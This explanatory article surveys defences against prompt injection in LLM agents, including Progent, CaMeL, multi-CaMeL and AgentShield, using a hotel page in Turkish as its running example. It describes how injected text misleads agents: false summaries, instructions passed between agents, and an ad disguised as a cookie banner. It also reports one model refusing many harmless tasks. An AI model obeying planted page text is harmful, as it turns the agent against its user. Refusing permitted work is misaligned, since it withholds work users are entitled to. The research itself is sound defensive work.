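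Language could still matter in some of these systems, because they rely on a language model that reads untrusted text. Progent, a least-privilege system, checks every tool call against fixed rules, but a language model writes the rules and can loosen them after seeing what a tool returned. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on a sample of AgentDojo tasks. On average, Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack aimed at the rule-writing model did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time, but it was the only attack of its kind that the researchers tried. A model that reads Turkish badly might loosen the rules too readily for a Turkish page, but nobody has tested this.

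In this test, the agent completed 45.2% of its tasks under attack without Progent and 27.1% with it. With Progent, it also needed about 15 times as many model calls.

### How CaMeL keeps the page out of the plan

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), combines planning in advance with data tracking. It divides the work between a privileged model, which plans, and a quarantined model, which reads. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. For the hotel page, the steps would be roughly these:

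1. The privileged model receives the user's request and a description of the tools, but not the page. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that opens the page, summarises it and returns the summary.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It opens the page and stores the text in a variable that the privileged model never sees.
3. When the program needs something from the text, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return information, usually in a fixed format.
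4. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with who may read it. A value that depends on the page keeps the page's tag.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments and their tags against security policies, which are short Python functions, and allows or blocks the call.

The agent can't sign up for the newsletter, because the program has no step that submits a form and the hotel owner's line can't add one. The quarantined model may follow the line, but that can only change the summary it returns.

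The tags matter when an action depends on something a stranger wrote. Nikolaou and colleagues describe a plan that reads a chat channel, extracts Bob's email address and sends Bob a message. An injection in the channel can't add a second message, but it could make the quarantined model return the wrong address. A policy against sending messages to addresses from untrusted sources would block the misdirected message, but it would also block the message when the address is correct.

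*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a guarantee of this kind for a mathematical model of such systems. If data is labelled untrusted, changing it cannot influence any value that the system treats as trusted. Translating the hotel owner's line from English into Turkish changes only untrusted data, so the theorem covers it. The real software may not match the model. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researchers who proved the theorem also found that CaMeL's interpreter sometimes labels a value as trusted even though it depends on an untrusted condition.

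*The Framing Gap* (2026) included a small test of this kind of separation, using attacks that tried to make an agent running on Llama 3.1 8B leak a secret. A defence that trains the model to resist injections still let 32.5% of reworded attacks through. With a CaMeL-style design, in which the part that read the page had no access to the secret, all 210 attempts failed, including 80 with new wording and 30 that used an unfamiliar encoding. Translation probably wouldn't help attacks against this design, since rewording and encoding didn't.

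### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Narisetty and colleagues report that in CaMeL's original evaluation, an agent under attack completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. With CaMeL, none of the attacks it is meant to stop succeeded, but the agent used nearly three times as many tokens.

The latest results, from October 2026, cover systems in which one agent hands parts of a task to others. Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and first ran CaMeL separately in each one. This cut the average attack success rate across five models from 12.9% to 0.2%. In every attack that still worked, one agent copied text from a web page into its instructions for another agent, whose privileged model then treated the text as a request from its user. Because the privileged model reads the planted text in these cases, the language of that text could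 matter again.

The researchers closed the gap with a version called multi-CaMeL, which passes such text between agents through a separate channel that the planner can't read. No attack succeeded against it. The table shows the share of 97 harmless tasks that each system completed and how often attacks succeeded without CaMeL.

| Model | Completed, no CaMeL | Completed, CaMeL in each agent | Completed, multi-CaMeL | Attack success, no CaMeL |
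|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 2.1% |

Fable 5's scores are low partly because it refused many of the harmless tasks. Of the 45 tasks it didn't refuse, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version. On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered GPT-5.5's score from 87.5% to 82.1% and Fable 5's from 88.4% to 67.0%.

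CaMeL reduced task completion less for the two strongest models than for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it also had less room to improve their security. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so in this test adding CaMeL lowered its task completion with no measurable benefit. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger, adaptive attacks might succeed against GPT-5.5. They also left CaMeL's data policies switched off, and strict policies would probably block some legitimate actions too.

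Most of the failures happened because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. If a web page shows that another step is necessary, a CaMeL agent can take it only if the plan already allows for it. AgentDojo rarely tests for this problem, since only six of its 97 tasks require a change of plan. All 60 tasks in *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) require one, and each contains a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. With four older models, CaMeL had an attack success rate of zero but completed none of these tasks, and Progent completed between 3% and 25%. GPT-4o completed 53% with no defence.

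One response is to plan for more possibilities. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL for agents that click and type on a screen. Their plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks. Of the 109 test tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection, the protected version completed 31 on the first attempt and 62 within five attempts.

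More branches also give a page more ways to influence what the agent does. In one of Foerster and colleagues' attacks, an advertisement imitated a cookie banner. The plan already had a step for dealing with cookie banners, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and ended up on another site without departing from its plan. The agent's choice of branch depends on the quarantined model's description of the page, and that model could be easier to fool in some languages than in others.

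### Catching a compromised agent by what it does

AgentShield, from Rassul and Rashid, assumes that some injections will work and checks the agent's tool calls for signs of them. It uses three kinds of trap. It adds fake tools that no ordinary task would need, with names that suggest data theft. It plants fake passwords and keys, and raises an alarm if one appears in an outgoing call. It also flags any value that isn't on an approved list, such as an unknown bank account or email domain. The checks happen before the tool runs, add less than 50 milliseconds, and don't use the text that the agent read.

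Rassul and Rashid wrote 176 attack prompts in English, Sorani Kurdish, Arabic, and a mixture of English and Kurdish. They used a translation service for the Kurdish and Arabic versions, which a native speaker reviewed. In the main test, they ran 128 of the prompts in each of AgentDojo's four simulated settings, or 512 runs per model. The table shows how often AgentShield raised an alarm. The last row shows how often attacks succeeded with no defence, which the paper reports only for all languages combined.

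| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5-mini | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms, English | 45.3% | 42.2% | 26.6% | 26.6% |
| Alarms, Sorani Kurdish | 34.4% | 39.1% | 24.3% | 24.7% |
| Alarms, Arabic | 39.1% | 35.9% | 25.8% | 25.8% |
| Alarms, English and Kurdish mixed | 32.8% | 39.1% | 26.6% | 26.2% |
| Attack success, all languages | 10.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 7.2% |

The alarm rates include attempts that the agent ignored, and an ignored injection doesn't normally set off a trap. GPT-4o-mini's lower rate in Kurdish could therefore mean that AgentShield missed more compromises or that the agent followed fewer Kurdish instructions. The second explanation seems more likely, because the traps work the same way in every language. Rassul and Rashid suggest that tokenisation is the cause, since Kurdish text takes two to four times as many tokens as English in OpenAI's tokenisers. That would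 affect how well the agent reads the instruction, but not how the traps work. Language made almost no difference on the two open models.

Some of the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. It gives the gap between English and Kurdish on GPT-4o-mini as 6.4 points, but the rates in the table differ by 10.9 points. It also reports that AgentShield caught 117 of 129 successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini and all 125 on GPT-5-mini. But a 10.0% success rate in 512 runs would be only about 51 successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini, and the success rate on GPT-5-mini was zero. The paper may define success differently in the two sets of figures. Until that is clear, its headline claim that AgentShield catches 90.7% to 100% of successful attacks on these two models is uncertain.

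The comparison with text detectors is more convincing. A widely used detector from the company ProtectAI wrongly flagged 2.1% of harmless English prompts, 75.0% of Arabic ones and 97.5% of Kurdish ones. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged no harmless prompts but missed almost 99% of the attacks in all three languages. AgentShield raised no false alarms in 485 ordinary runs, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below 0.8%. However, those runs used only GPT-4o-mini and AgentDojo's standard tasks, which are in English.

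Rassul and Rashid also trained a classifier on patterns in the tool calls, such as how many tools the agent used and whether it gathered data before changing something. After training on English attacks only, it reached an F1 score of 0.997 on the other languages, which suggests that a hijacked agent behaves similarly whatever the attacker's language. However, the classifier learned only from compromises that had set off a trap, so its score doesn't cover those AgentShield misses.

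Another 48 prompts simulated attackers who knew about the defence, some of them in full detail. The defence detected every prompt that succeeded against the two OpenAI models, but missed seven of the 41 that succeeded against the open models. It missed all seven because of gaps in its check for approved values, which were unrelated to language. An injection that sends a message to an approved contact, or only changes what the agent tells its user, wouldn't set off any of the traps.

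### Fixed attacks, revised attacks and false answers

These tests mostly used fixed attack texts. Chen and colleagues' adaptive attacks, described earlier, show how misleading results from fixed texts can be. The table gives the attack success rates for each agent, separating attacks meant to produce a false answer from those meant to change something, such as a file or a message.

| Agent | Fixed injection | Revised, change of state | Revised, false answer | Revised, all goals |
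|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 7.90% | 40.57% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 28.52% | 81.43% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 59.45% | 86.00% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 83.51% | 96.86% | 92.87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 82.13% | 98.00% | 93.55% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 90.03% | 96.86% | 95.02% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 91.41% | 97.00% | 95.41% |

Fixed injections were a poor guide to how the agents ranked. Kimi K2 looked more than three times as resistant to them as Claude Sonnet 5, but against revised injections Kimi K2 did worst of all the agents and Sonnet 5 did best.

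Comparisons between languages could go wrong in the same way. A test that replays the same texts in English and Turkish might find success rates of 2% and 4%. Researchers would need about 1,100 attacks in each language to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Even if the difference were real, it would be tiny compared with what revision achieved against every agent in the table, and it might disappear or reverse once attackers began revising their texts. Fixed texts are a fair model of a website owner who writes one line and never learns what happened, but not of a persistent attacker.

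A fair comparison would give a persistent attacker the same number of attempts in each language and record how many it took to succeed once. Chen and colleagues don't report their results for adaptive attacks by language.

### When the harm is in the answer

Limits on an agent's actions don't stop attacks that only change its answer. Narisetty and colleagues point out that CaMeL's designers explicitly exclude such attacks from its goals. These attacks also work best. Revised attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 40.57% of the time when they aimed for a false answer and 7.90% when they aimed for a change of state. The published rates imply that about nine in ten of the successful attacks on Sonnet 5 changed only its answer, partly because the test contained more attacks of that kind.

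The hotel's visitor would struggle to notice a false answer. Someone who reads Turkish could open the page and see that the praise came from the owner, but this user asked for a summary because they can't read Turkish. Language therefore still matters, because it may affect how easily the model that reads the page is misled and it affects whether the user can catch the mistake. No restriction on tools would have prevented the altered reviews in the test with academic papers described earlier.

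A dishonest hotel owner can gain more from an injection than from simply writing that the hotel is the best in town. Most people discount a hotel's praise of itself, but they are less likely to discount the same claim when their own agent makes it.

A better defense is to restrict what the reading model can return. The program could ask for only the room types, prices and breakfast hours instead of a free summary, leaving no place for a recommendation. This works equally well for a Turkish page and an English one. But the reading model could still be tricked into returning a false price, and the user would lose any useful information outside those fields. The software could also show the sentence behind each claim with a separate translation, so the user could see that a recommendation came from the owner. The translation would have to come from a system that only translates, and even that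 system might misread the sentence.

### When the user has to approve

When a stranger's text has to influence what an agent does, the agent can ask the user to approve each action, but this may not stop an attack. Narisetty and colleagues argue that an attacker can try to deceive the user too, and that frequent requests lead people to approve without reading. They base this on the systems' design and did not test it on users. Requests also interrupt the work. Li and colleagues found that agents often stopped to ask for confirmation and left the task unfinished, so they told the agents not to ask.

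A language barrier makes some approvals much harder to judge than others. A user who reads no Turkish can easily judge the request "Submit your email address to this hotel's newsletter?" But if they have asked the agent to write to the hotel about a late arrival, and it shows them a message in Turkish to approve, they can't tell whether the message also cancels their booking.

Software can reduce this problem by using the details of the tool call to describe the action in the user's language. The recipient, the amount of money and the name of the file are the same in any language. For the text of a message, the user needs a translation that doesn't come from the agent that wrote it. A firm limit on the agent's actions also helps when users approve too much. Narisetty and colleagues report that when Progent's developers simulated a user who approved everything, the developers' adaptive attacks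 still succeeded only about 0.5% to 4.2% of the time.

### When the agent needs broad permissions

The most practical objection to limiting an agent's actions is that people want agents that can do many things. Willison quotes researchers who collected safer designs for agents in 2025. They acknowledge that their designs work by preventing agents from solving arbitrary tasks, and they consider this a good trade-off. It clearly is for the hotel page, since summarising a page requires almost no permissions. But CaMeL failed on all of Li and colleagues' tasks, which suggests that the trade-off is worse for an assistant that handles someone's email, calendar and shopping.

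Some useful tasks depend partly on what a stranger's text says. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads an email and, if it is a meeting request, adds the meeting to the calendar. A CaMeL plan can include that step in advance and take only the date and time from the email, so an email in Turkish could put a false meeting in the calendar but couldn't make the agent forward the user's messages. Limiting the agent's actions is hardest when the user says "do whatever this email asks", because the email then determines which actions the task requires.

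Better planning can recover some of the tasks that these limits block. Nikolaou and colleagues added a step to CaMeL that checks the whole plan against the rules before the agent uses any tool. If the plan breaks a rule, the software sends a description of the problem to the privileged model, which tries to repair the plan. A task that would have failed halfway can then go ahead in a permitted form, although the check also rejects some safe plans. The check can't help when the agent has to read the page to find out which steps are needed.

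Developers can also split permissions between agents, so that the one that reads strangers' messages can't send any. But an assistant that answers email has to do both, so its developer would still have to test the model and the detector in the languages of the emails it receives.
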